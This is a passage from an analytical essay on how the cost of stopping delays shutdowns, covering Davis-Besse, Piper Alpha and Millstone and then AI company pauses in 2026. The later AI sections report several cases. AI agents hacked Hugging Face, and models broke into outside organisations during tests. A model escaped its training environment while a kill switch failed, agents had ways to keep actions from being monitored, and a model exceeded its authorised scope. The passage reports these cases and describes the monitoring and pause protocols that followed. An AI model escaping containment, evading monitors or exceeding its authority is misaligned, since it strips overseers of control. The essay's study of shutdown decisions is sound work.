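A steel cap six inches thick, called the vessel head, closes the top of the reactor vessel. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles ran through it, and most of them held the control rods that slow or stop the nuclear reaction. In early 2001, engineers at the similar Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running nearly halfway around two of its nozzles. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside could throw the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

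That August, the Commission wrote to the owners of all 69 American reactors of this general type. It wanted the owners of the twelve reactors most at risk to inspect the nozzles by 31 December, which required shutting the reactors down, or to explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel the reactor anyway.

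*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002), a report by the Commission's internal investigator, the Inspector General, records what FirstEnergy's managers said they had told officials. They said they had explained what it would cost to shut down twice within a few months. They had also warned that the region might run short of electricity in winter, that specialist inspectors were hard to book, and that a separate inspection would expose workers to more radiation.

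FirstEnergy also cited its earlier inspections, which had covered 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, hid most of the others.

The Commission's staff were not persuaded, and drafted an order to stop the reactor by 31 December. William Travers, the agency's executive director, sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. The draft, attached to Travers (2001), *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, states that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. Three of the six had the more dangerous kind of crack, which runs around the nozzle. Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leaks from this part of the reactor, so the staff thought it "highly probable" that the plant was already violating its licence.

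### The counter-offer

A week later, officials told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that FirstEnergy offered the next day to shut the reactor down by 16 February. Until then, it would run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The Commission accepted within days and never issued the order.

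*Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (Gunter and Lochbaum, 2002), a hostile account by two critics of the Commission, quotes an e-mail from an official who had already worked out how much the cracks would grow by the new date. He counted a month of growth at the normal temperature as one unit. Stopping on 31 December would allow one unit, and stopping at the end of March would allow four. The offer would allow 2.1, because the cracks would grow for two and a half months at 84 per cent of the usual speed. He called this "a pretty good compromise". His calculation compared the dates, but it could not show that even one more unit was safe, because nobody knew how long the cracks already were.

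The other concessions were worth little. According to GAO, one official regarded them as "window dressing", since running seven degrees cooler for seven weeks would hardly affect the cracks. The staff did think that an operator with no other duties would reduce the risk considerably, but after accepting the offer they learned that this operator would have other duties.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February. In March, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head and found three cracked nozzles, much as the staff had predicted. They also found an unexpected hole the size of a pineapple, where leaking acid had eaten through the steel down to a stainless lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had bulged and started to crack.

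The Commission preliminarily estimated that the head could have lasted another two to thirteen months. At the low end of that range, it would have failed about two weeks after the date FirstEnergy had originally wanted for the shutdown.

The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, including $348 million for replacement power. The seven-week delay added little to this cost, because the reactor head was already ruined by 31 December. Finding the leak a few years earlier would have saved much more than avoiding the delay.

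### Years of smaller signs

There had been plenty of opportunities to find it. GAO lists several measurements that changed sharply from about 1998.

| Sign of a leak | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water lost to unknown leaks | About 0.06 gallons a minute | Up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a valve repair |
| Cleaning acid off the air coolers | Seldom necessary | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
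| Filters on the radiation monitors | Replaced monthly | Clogged hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 |

FirstEnergy made cleaning the coolers a routine job. For more than a decade, mainly to save money, it had put off alterations that would have made the vessel head easier to inspect. When the reactor was offline, the restart schedule limited how much acid workers could remove. Each of these choices saved a little money or time. None was a decision about whether to stop the reactor, but together they left the company without the evidence it would later need to make that decision.

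The Commission's inspectors knew about most of the signs but did not understand what they meant. The Commission considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. The leak that made the hole probably released about 0.025 gallons a minute, and the licence required the company to trace an unknown leak only when it reached one gallon a minute.

### Proof that only a shutdown could supply

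The Commission could order a shutdown if a plant was clearly violating its licence. A leaking nozzle would have been a clear violation, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that a leak was likely. But officials believed that they needed direct proof of a leak before they could order a shutdown, and nobody could inspect the nozzles while the reactor was running, a situation GAO called a "Catch-22".

The indirect evidence was strong. Given only that six out of six similar reactors had leaked, a standard formula for such cases, (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), would put the chance of a leak in the seventh at 87.5 per cent. A rule that required certainty would treat this the same as a chance of 5 per cent.

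Richard Meserve, the Commission's chairman, denied that the agency had set a standard of absolute proof. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003) conceded that the staff could not have based an order on a licence violation without an established leak. But he said the draft order rested on the possibility of a hazardous condition, which needed no such proof. He was right about the draft. It would have resolved the bind by making FirstEnergy show that the nozzles were sound before restarting, but the Commission never issued it.

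In its first 28 years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered only one operating power plant to shut down. It issued that order to Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, which an inspector could discover without stopping the reactor.

The staff had no proof either way, so they estimated the risk. They put the chance of a nozzle failing and releasing coolant at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that this would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Together, these give a yearly chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500. For the extra seven weeks, the staff estimated a chance of about 1 in 200,000. That was ten times the level that the Commission's guidance suggested for relaxing a licence condition, though officials replied that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere for short periods.

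On cost alone, the estimate favoured waiting. Davis-Besse paid about $550,000 a day for replacement power during a routine outage, so a separate inspection lasting a hypothetical two weeks would have cost about $7.7 million. Even if core damage cost society $100 billion, the shutdown would have been worthwhile only if it reduced the probability of core damage by more than about 1 in 13,000. An official who trusted the estimate could therefore have approved the delay without giving the company's interests special weight.

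Consultants to GAO found that the estimate had left out corrosion, although French plants had reported the problem in the previous decade. They also thought a proper calculation of the uncertainty would have shown the figure to be of doubtful value. A payment or penalty would have corrected the estimate only if it had led somebody to look for corrosion.

### Whether the owner's finances drove the delay

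The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He did not accuse the staff of breaking the agency's rules by considering costs, since one of the Commission's goals was to avoid burdening companies unnecessarily. But he found that the delay conflicted with another goal, prompt inspection of the most vulnerable plants.

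Meserve rejected this finding on behalf of all the commissioners. He replied that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the nozzle cracks posed no significant safety concern before mid-February, and that the inspection had proved them right about the cracks. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by a hole that nobody knew about. In a letter written the day before, Meserve said that a safety judgement, not the company's costs, had guided the decision.

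The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. George Mulley of the Inspector General's office told the trade magazine ENR that he stood by the report, but that it did not say the staff had sacrificed public safety or given finances too much weight. People can believe that a delay is safe and still have looked for reasons to believe so because the alternative was expensive. The auditors and negotiators in the experiments described earlier seem to have done something similar.

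GAO examined the agency's records and found nothing to support or refute the Commission's denial. This is weak evidence for either side, because officials kept no record of the meeting where they made the decision and did not send FirstEnergy their reasons until a year later. GAO did learn that the staff agreed less fully than Meserve implied. Some worried about letting the reactor keep running, although none told managers that a nozzle was likely to fail.

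There is better evidence that costs influenced the original deadline. According to the Inspector General's report, the staff had no scientific basis for choosing 31 December, and picked it because it gave companies five months to arrange an inspection. Gunter and Lochbaum quote an official who wrote in November that the agency could justify closing the plants at once, but that doing so while they waited for equipment would be "clearly punitive". Because the staff had chosen the date for convenience, they found it hard to explain why running until 31 December was acceptable but running until 16 February was not, which made the deadline easy to bargain over. FirstEnergy had challenged them on this point since the start of October.

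The delay until February is a less clear case of a late shutdown than it looks in light of the hole, because the risk the staff estimated from the evidence they had at the time was too low to justify the cost of stopping earlier. FirstEnergy's failure to trace its leaks is a much clearer case.

The NRC has since trained its inspectors to recognise corrosion and leaks, and changed how it assesses whether a company puts safety first. But it rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, because it thought its existing guidance was sufficient.

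### The plants that inspected on time

By 1 November 2001, ten of the twelve reactors most at risk had either completed a satisfactory inspection or planned a shutdown for one before the deadline. By mid-November, the Commission had results from six of them, and inspectors had found small cracks around the nozzles of four. The eleventh, D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan, received an extension to 19 January. It had been offline for about a month that autumn, so its nozzles had spent less time deteriorating.

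Some of the ten had to be persuaded. In mid-October, the staff still listed the replies for Surry 2 and North Anna 2, both owned by Dominion Energy, as unsatisfactory. Gunter and Lochbaum report that Dominion agreed to shut down both reactors early while officials were preparing shutdown orders. They conclude that Dominion gave in to the threat, while FirstEnergy resisted and was right that the Commission would not carry it out.

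This is plausible, but stopping may not have cost every company the same. Some owners could inspect during refuelling stops already planned within the five-month window, so their extra cost was small. FirstEnergy's planned stop fell just outside it. Most owners met the deadline when a regulator was pressing them, but the comparison doesn't show that they would have done so if stopping had cost them as much as it would have cost FirstEnergy.

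### Piper Alpha

FirstEnergy and the Commission had months to decide, but the managers of two North Sea oil platforms had only minutes on the evening of 6 July 1988. A leak on a neighbouring platform, Piper Alpha, had caused an explosion and a fire, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990.

An operator in Piper's control room pressed the emergency shutdown button soon after the first explosion. But the platforms Claymore and Tartan sent their oil ashore through pipelines connected to Piper's, and as long as they kept pumping, the pressure could force oil back towards Piper's broken pipework and feed the fire. Claymore kept producing for about an hour.

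Occidental owned both Piper and Claymore, and Texaco owned Tartan. British law made each platform's manager responsible for safety on board, which included the power to halt production, though popular accounts often say that the managers on Claymore and Tartan had no permission to stop. Cullen criticised both managers for being slow to act. A manager who has the authority to stop may still want somebody onshore to share the responsibility, and calling them takes time.

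The usual explanation for the delay is the cost of a shutdown, since restarting production could take days. The managers also seem to have hoped that Piper's crew would soon control the fire, in which case a shutdown would have lost that production for nothing. Their employers would have known by the next morning that the shutdown had been needless. The danger from continuing production was mostly to people on another platform.

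It is uncertain how many lives an earlier stop would have saved. The gas pipelines to Piper already held large amounts of gas under high pressure, and the first burst about twenty minutes after the explosion. Stopping production elsewhere could not have emptied that pipeline before it burst. Still, the managers did not know this when they decided to keep pumping.

Companies that rent computers to a dangerous AI agent, or supply the model it relies on, could find themselves in Claymore's position. They might learn of the emergency from someone else, be unsure how serious it is, and have to give up income to help contain it.

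### Cost-cutting at Northeast Utilities

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut. *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (MacAvoy and Rosenthal, 2005) argues that the company's executives expected competition to lower electricity prices and set out to make it a low-cost producer. The executives held down spending on the nuclear plants for many years while maintenance problems accumulated.

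George Galatis, an engineer at the company, objected to how workers refuelled Millstone 1. They were supposed to let the used fuel cool for 250 hours before moving it into a storage pool. A *Time* magazine investigation in March 1996 reported that they had sometimes started after 65 hours, and that each day offline cost about $500,000 in replacement power. Starting 185 hours early would have saved nearly $4 million if it shortened the outage by the same amount.

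By the end of that month, all three reactors were offline, and the Commission later required a vote of its members before any could restart. Millstone 3 returned to service in 1998 and Millstone 2 in 1999, but Millstone 1 never restarted. In 1999, the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including making false statements to the Commission, and agreed to pay $10 million.

At $500,000 a day, replacement power for a reactor costs $365 million over two years offline, about 95 times what the company could have saved by rushing one refuelling. Even a company that cared only about profit would have spent more on maintenance if it had looked far enough ahead. Executives may not look that far ahead if investors judge them on this year's earnings, or if they expect to leave before the problems appear.

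The order of events does not prove that cost-cutting caused the closure. Many utilities were cutting costs in the 1990s, and the reactors that later passed to owners who sold power at market prices ran more without a measurable decline in safety. Millstone may have differed more in where its managers cut, or in how they treated engineers who complained, than in wanting to save money.

### Taking the choice away

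Nuclear plants also have arrangements that leave no time to weigh the cost of a shutdown. The fastest is the automatic trip. If a sensor reading such as pressure, power or coolant flow passes a set limit, the protection system drops the control rods into the core within seconds, without an operator having to act. Operators can also trip the reactor themselves.

A trip can also reduce both late and needless stops. A common design uses four sensors to measure each quantity and stops the reactor when at least two report a problem. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of real problems and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. The table compares a single sensor with this design, assuming that sensors fail independently.

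| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real problem | Chance of a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any two of four sensors | About 1 in 250,000 | About 1 in 1,700 |

Unlike payments and penalties, extra sensors improve the evidence itself, though they help much less if one fault affects all four.

Operating limits in the plant's licence cover slower problems. At Davis-Besse, the company had to shut down within 36 hours if it found a leak from the reactor vessel or its nozzles. It could not delay until a shutdown would cost less, and it did not have to estimate the probability of a disaster. A fixed time limit also gives less influence to the pressures that worried the Commission in its policy on state incentive schemes.

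Such limits work only if somebody can measure what triggers them. The trip system at Davis-Besse did not shut the reactor down, because pressure and coolant flow stayed normal while the acid ate into the steel. The 36-hour rule applied once somebody found a leak, so FirstEnergy could keep the reactor running until then. The limit of one gallon a minute for leaks from unknown sources dated from 1973 and was based on what instruments could then measure, not on how much acid it takes to make a hole. At Oconee, the cracked nozzles had leaked less than a gallon a year.

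According to GAO, French regulators required a thorough examination of the nozzles at every refuelling, even if no leak had been found, and more frequent examinations wherever cracks appeared. Repeated inspections became so expensive that plants replaced the whole vessel head when they found signs of cracking. Operators no longer had to decide whether the danger justified a shutdown, and the rule made removing the danger cheaper than monitoring it.

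Rules for AI could copy the French approach more easily than the automatic trip, because nobody can yet measure a model's hidden objectives the way a sensor measures pressure. Most of the legal duties to stop AI systems described earlier apply only after an incident or an official demand. A halt for inspection could be scheduled after a fixed period or before each large increase in computing power, without requiring a measurement, an incident or a demand. Each halt would cost money, including the many in which inspectors found nothing.

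### The stops that nobody investigates

All three cases are known in detail because something went badly wrong. If Claymore's manager had stopped production at once, or FirstEnergy had replaced the vessel head in 1999, a public inquiry would have had little reason to take place. Accident reports therefore omit most of the decisions needed to show how often money delays a shutdown.

Suppose operators in each of two industries face 1,000 decisions about whether to stop, all under financial pressure. They stop too late 20 times in the first industry and 200 times in the second, but only one late stop in each industry ends in disaster and leads to a detailed report. Both reports describe similar warnings and concerns about lost revenue, so a reader could not tell from them that late stops were ten times as common in the second industry.

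The reports also can't show that financial pressure caused the delays. Stopping nearly always costs money, so investigators who look for concern about money will usually find it. If managers worried about costs in nine out of ten late shutdowns, that would suggest the worry caused delay only if they worried less often in timely ones. Knowing the outcome can also make a warning look clearer than it was at the time, as Meserve complained.

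Case reports are more useful for tracing how economic pressure delays a shutdown, because they show steps that statistics miss. At Davis-Besse, the company saved money on the inspections that would have shown the danger, then used the lack of proof to argue for more time before shutting down. Someone designing rules for AI companies can guard against that sequence without knowing how common it is.

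The Davis-Besse investigation also provides a small comparison group, because the Commission asked the operators of twelve reactors the same question at once. Two reactors missed the deadline, one for a reason the Commission's staff accepted. But these twelve were already under unusual scrutiny, and they are far too few to give a rate for the industry.

An AI company could collect the missing cases itself by recording every time an employee proposed stopping a system. The company would have to record what the employee knew, what managers expected stopping it to cost and what they decided, all before anyone knew the outcome.

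## What AI companies have done when stopping was expensive

AI companies don't publish records like that. But they have announced several pauses and decisions to withhold releases, nearly all in 2026, and we can use these to estimate roughly what each company gave up. An earlier case, at OpenAI in 2023, didn't involve a pause but showed how much power employees with shares can have over a board.

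### OpenAI's board and the pending share sale

In 2023, a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Its independent directors held no shares, so they had no financial reason to put profit first. On 17 November, they and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with the board.

OpenAI's employees had money at stake when the board dismissed Altman. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and a Microsoft executive publicly promised to match their pay. Altman returned within five days, most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, and the share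 sale later went ahead.

The employees may have had other motives. Many liked Altman, and others distrusted a board that would not explain itself. In their letter, they complained that the board had told managers the company's destruction could be "consistent with the mission".

The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 was not a decision to stop an AI system. ChatGPT kept running throughout, and the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI, found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Still, the firing shows a weakness in leaving a shutdown to directors who own no shares. They may judge the danger more fairly, but they depend on people with shares to carry out their decision.

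### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

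A company that pauses for two months can still be first if it is eight months ahead, but not if it is one month ahead. The new policy therefore leaves open a pause when a company would lose relatively little by stopping, but not when it would lose the most.

There is a reasonable argument for this change. If Anthropic pauses alone while a rival continues, it loses its position and may leave the world in about as much danger as before. But the change shows how little a voluntary pledge binds the company that made it. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the old promise, and Anthropic had no money in escrow that it would forfeit by withdrawing it.

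### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all stopped or delayed something in 2026 on safety or security grounds.

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Claude Mythos, until June | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, July and August | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | A hack by its own agents, then test results for a new model |
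| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and internal use of its strongest models, for 11 days | A model's escape onto the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority |
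| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next base model, for at least six weeks | A decision to raise its standards |

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also spent two weeks without training its latest models intended for release by reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI later reported that it had delayed the largest planned run until 28 August.

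In the same weeks, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model that it said had not taken part in the hack. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, its Preparedness Framework, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this was the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after the announcement.

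The summer pause also led OpenAI to change who decides to stop. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it now pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes stopping the default when the evidence is unclear, whereas officials at Davis-Besse believed they needed proof of a leak before they could order a shutdown. The time limit also leaves little time to discuss what a stop would cost. The rule is easier to follow in research, where a false alarm interrupts an experiment, than it would be for a product with millions of paying users.

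Anthropic took its August measures after discovering that its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), called such slowdowns a good first step, but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of "ad hoc decisions". He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

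OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September. According to the headline, a kill switch had also failed. OpenAI halted the affected run, then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it told teams of its own agents to try to break out of their test environments. Some reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming. It also improved its monitoring and its means of shutting agents down.

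OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The evaluators had found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI itself made the decision to resume, and training had been running for three weeks before the public could read an outside assessment.

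Less detail is available about two of the withheld releases. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay of a Muse model in mid-September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so it could delay a model without losing much of its current income.

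Anthropic's last delay of the year was unusual because no incident had prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he explains that Anthropic moved the start from November to January to give itself time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

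### What the pauses cost

None of the seven measures in the table took away a product that customers were already using. OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT during both of its training pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, shortly before or while it was postponing its next base model. Anthropic withdrew its best models from every customer only once in 2026, after a government ordered it to restrict them.

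The companies still had to pay for their computers. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much its idle chips cost. As a rough estimate, 100,000 GPUs would cost $7.2 million a day at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour each. The table compares this with OpenAI's sales, using the annualized revenue of $50 billion mentioned earlier.

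| What stops | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 100,000 processors, for 11 days | $79 million |
| 100,000 processors, for two weeks | $101 million |
| 100,000 processors, for six weeks | $302 million |
| All of OpenAI's sales, for 11 days | $1.5 billion |

On these figures, leaving the whole cluster idle for two weeks would cost less than one day's sales. Stopping sales for 11 days would cost about 19 times as much as leaving the cluster idle for that long.

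The real cost of idle equipment was probably lower, because OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and safety work. It could also have used some processors to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. When capacity is that scarce, a training pause can free machines the company needs for other work, if it can reassign them quickly. If it can't, the idle machines cost more than their rent, because the company also loses revenue from the customers it turns away.

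New safeguards can cost more than the pause in which a company introduces them. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. If all 100,000 processors were doing monitored work, the monitoring would cost about $530 million a year, more than five times the cost of leaving them idle for two weeks. In *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, Deutscher (2026) suggests that OpenAI might eventually have to raise its prices to cover the monitoring.

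For Anthropic's six-week delay, idle equipment could be more expensive. Its full SpaceXAI capacity will cost roughly $100 million a day, so leaving a tenth of it idle for six weeks would waste $420 million, a little over two days' sales. But Anthropic could instead use the machines for other research or to serve customers.

Lost time may cost more than idle machines. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were 12 weeks, a six-week delay would halve it. If the next model would have raised sales by 10 per cent, releasing it six weeks later would cost nearly $780 million at the current rate of revenue. Anthropic might not recover this money later, because customers soon move on to newer models. It might limit the loss by shortening a later stage of training, but that would leave less time for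 safety work.

Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back from February to June was probably expensive. Amodei wrote in October that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter essay from techtrenches.dev. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed to OpenAI's revenue shortfall that autumn, though competition could explain some or all of the shortfall.

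In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say the September pause did real harm to the company's competitive position. Their claim is plausible even though the direct expense was small. Researchers lost 11 days of experiments, and the company had to rebuild parts of its research environment. After the summer pause, OpenAI had also written of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of research tasks were still waiting for permission to resume.

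### What people inside the companies report

Many people who work on frontier models say competition keeps them from slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. Axios reported that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared explosive growth in AI capabilities to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and argued that survival depended on coordination.

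The signatories asked for a stop that would apply to everyone. Each company would lose much less from this than from stopping alone, because it wouldn't fall behind its rivals. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the signatories would accept a joint slowdown, but weaker evidence that they would support slowing down their own company while its competitors carried on. In September, Altman likewise told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, although agreement could be difficult. A few days later, he said that giving safety more attention would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

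Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Anthropic went public about ten weeks later. His choice shows that at least one employee put his view of the danger above a large financial interest.

However, resigning did not halt any system. Employees who leave out of conscience can no longer raise an alarm from inside, and the colleagues who stay are less worried or more attached to their shares, so on average they will be slower to call for a stop. Unvested shares can encourage this sorting, because the people most willing to give them up leave first.

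### Willing to stop, or willing to stop briefly

On a generous reading, companies will stop even when stopping costs them money. No American law required any of the measures in the table. For about four months, Anthropic held back a model it could have sold, and it later delayed its next one though no incident had forced it to. It disclosed that delay in its prospectus, while it was trying to attract investors. OpenAI delayed its largest training run, and after the September escape it stopped work on models that had not been involved.

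A more sceptical reading is that companies stop briefly, usually after something has gone wrong, and only where their current revenue is safe. Three of the seven measures came after AI systems had got out of their test environments. The two OpenAI training pauses with known end dates lasted 11 days and two weeks, though OpenAI's largest run was on hold for longer. In each case, the company itself judged when it was safe to continue.

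In the worked model, which uses invented figures, a purely selfish operator accepts a $5 billion stop only if the probability of disaster is above 10 per cent. For a pause that costs $0.3 billion, the estimate above for a six-week halt, the threshold falls to 0.6 per cent. A company that cared only about money would therefore also have paused training in 2026 if it thought the danger was above 0.6 per cent. It would have had a reason to pause even without fearing a catastrophe, because another hack could bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

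OpenAI's training pauses are weak evidence of how the company would behave if stopping cost ten or a hundred times as much. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is better evidence, because it lasted longer and used up part of the company's lead. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra may be too, depending on how long it lasted and what OpenAI could sell instead. Both decisions involved income the companies had not yet begun to earn. Withdrawing a best-selling model for several months, on unclear evidence and while rivals kept selling theirs, would be a much harder test than any of the seven measures.

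The available cases, unlike accident reports, probably make the companies look more cautious than they are, because companies announce their pauses but have no reason to publicise proposals to pause that managers rejected. Outsiders might hear of the same three pauses whether managers accepted three of four proposals or three of thirty.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That promise depends on the judgment of people who have an interest in concluding that AI can be built safely, just as the negotiators in the experiments described earlier had an interest in one answer.

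### Whether calls for a slowdown serve commercial ends

Critics suspect that the companies profit from talking about danger. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main complaints about the staff letter. Critics called it virtue signalling, naive about China and an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. They also objected that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The newsletter treats all of these criticisms as having some merit.

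The newsletter Techtrenches.dev published a more detailed case against Anthropic. The company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed among the risks to investors that it was delaying pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Five weeks later, when the shares were trading, Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) is one of the news reports that led with it. The newsletter's author points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or could check when the work began, and that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 had repeatedly come close to a product launch or a financing round. He concedes that he can't prove anyone planned this.

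Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, which would add roughly $100 billion to its value. But the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, and careful investors already knew about the delay from the prospectus. The rise suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss, though it can't show that they rewarded Anthropic for it.

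The proposed rules could also help the companies that are already ahead. Amodei wants a law that would make leading developers assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, give evaluators employee-like access, and limit how fast they use AI to build better AI. According to techtrenches.dev, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for that purpose. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with exceptions for safety and security work. Techtrenches.dev argues that a company that has just completed an $81 billion share offering can easily afford such rules, while a smaller company trying to catch up would face the same costs with far less money.

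One reply is that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A small developer would face them once its model was capable enough to be dangerous, and by then it would probably have raised a lot of money. The rules could still discourage investors from backing new competitors.

Another reply is that the delay was real and was only part of what Anthropic gave up. Even techtrenches.dev believes Anthropic moved the start date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

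One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, as in Gan's model. This weakens the complaint that the companies could simply stop by themselves, and it justifies asking for such a rule. But companies can also use it as an excuse for never taking a smaller step alone, such as withholding a particular model.

Amodei openly uses commercial advantage in a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", in which safe practices attract employees and sometimes customers, so competitors have to copy them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. He also thinks that what Anthropic considers the top is still far from adequate.

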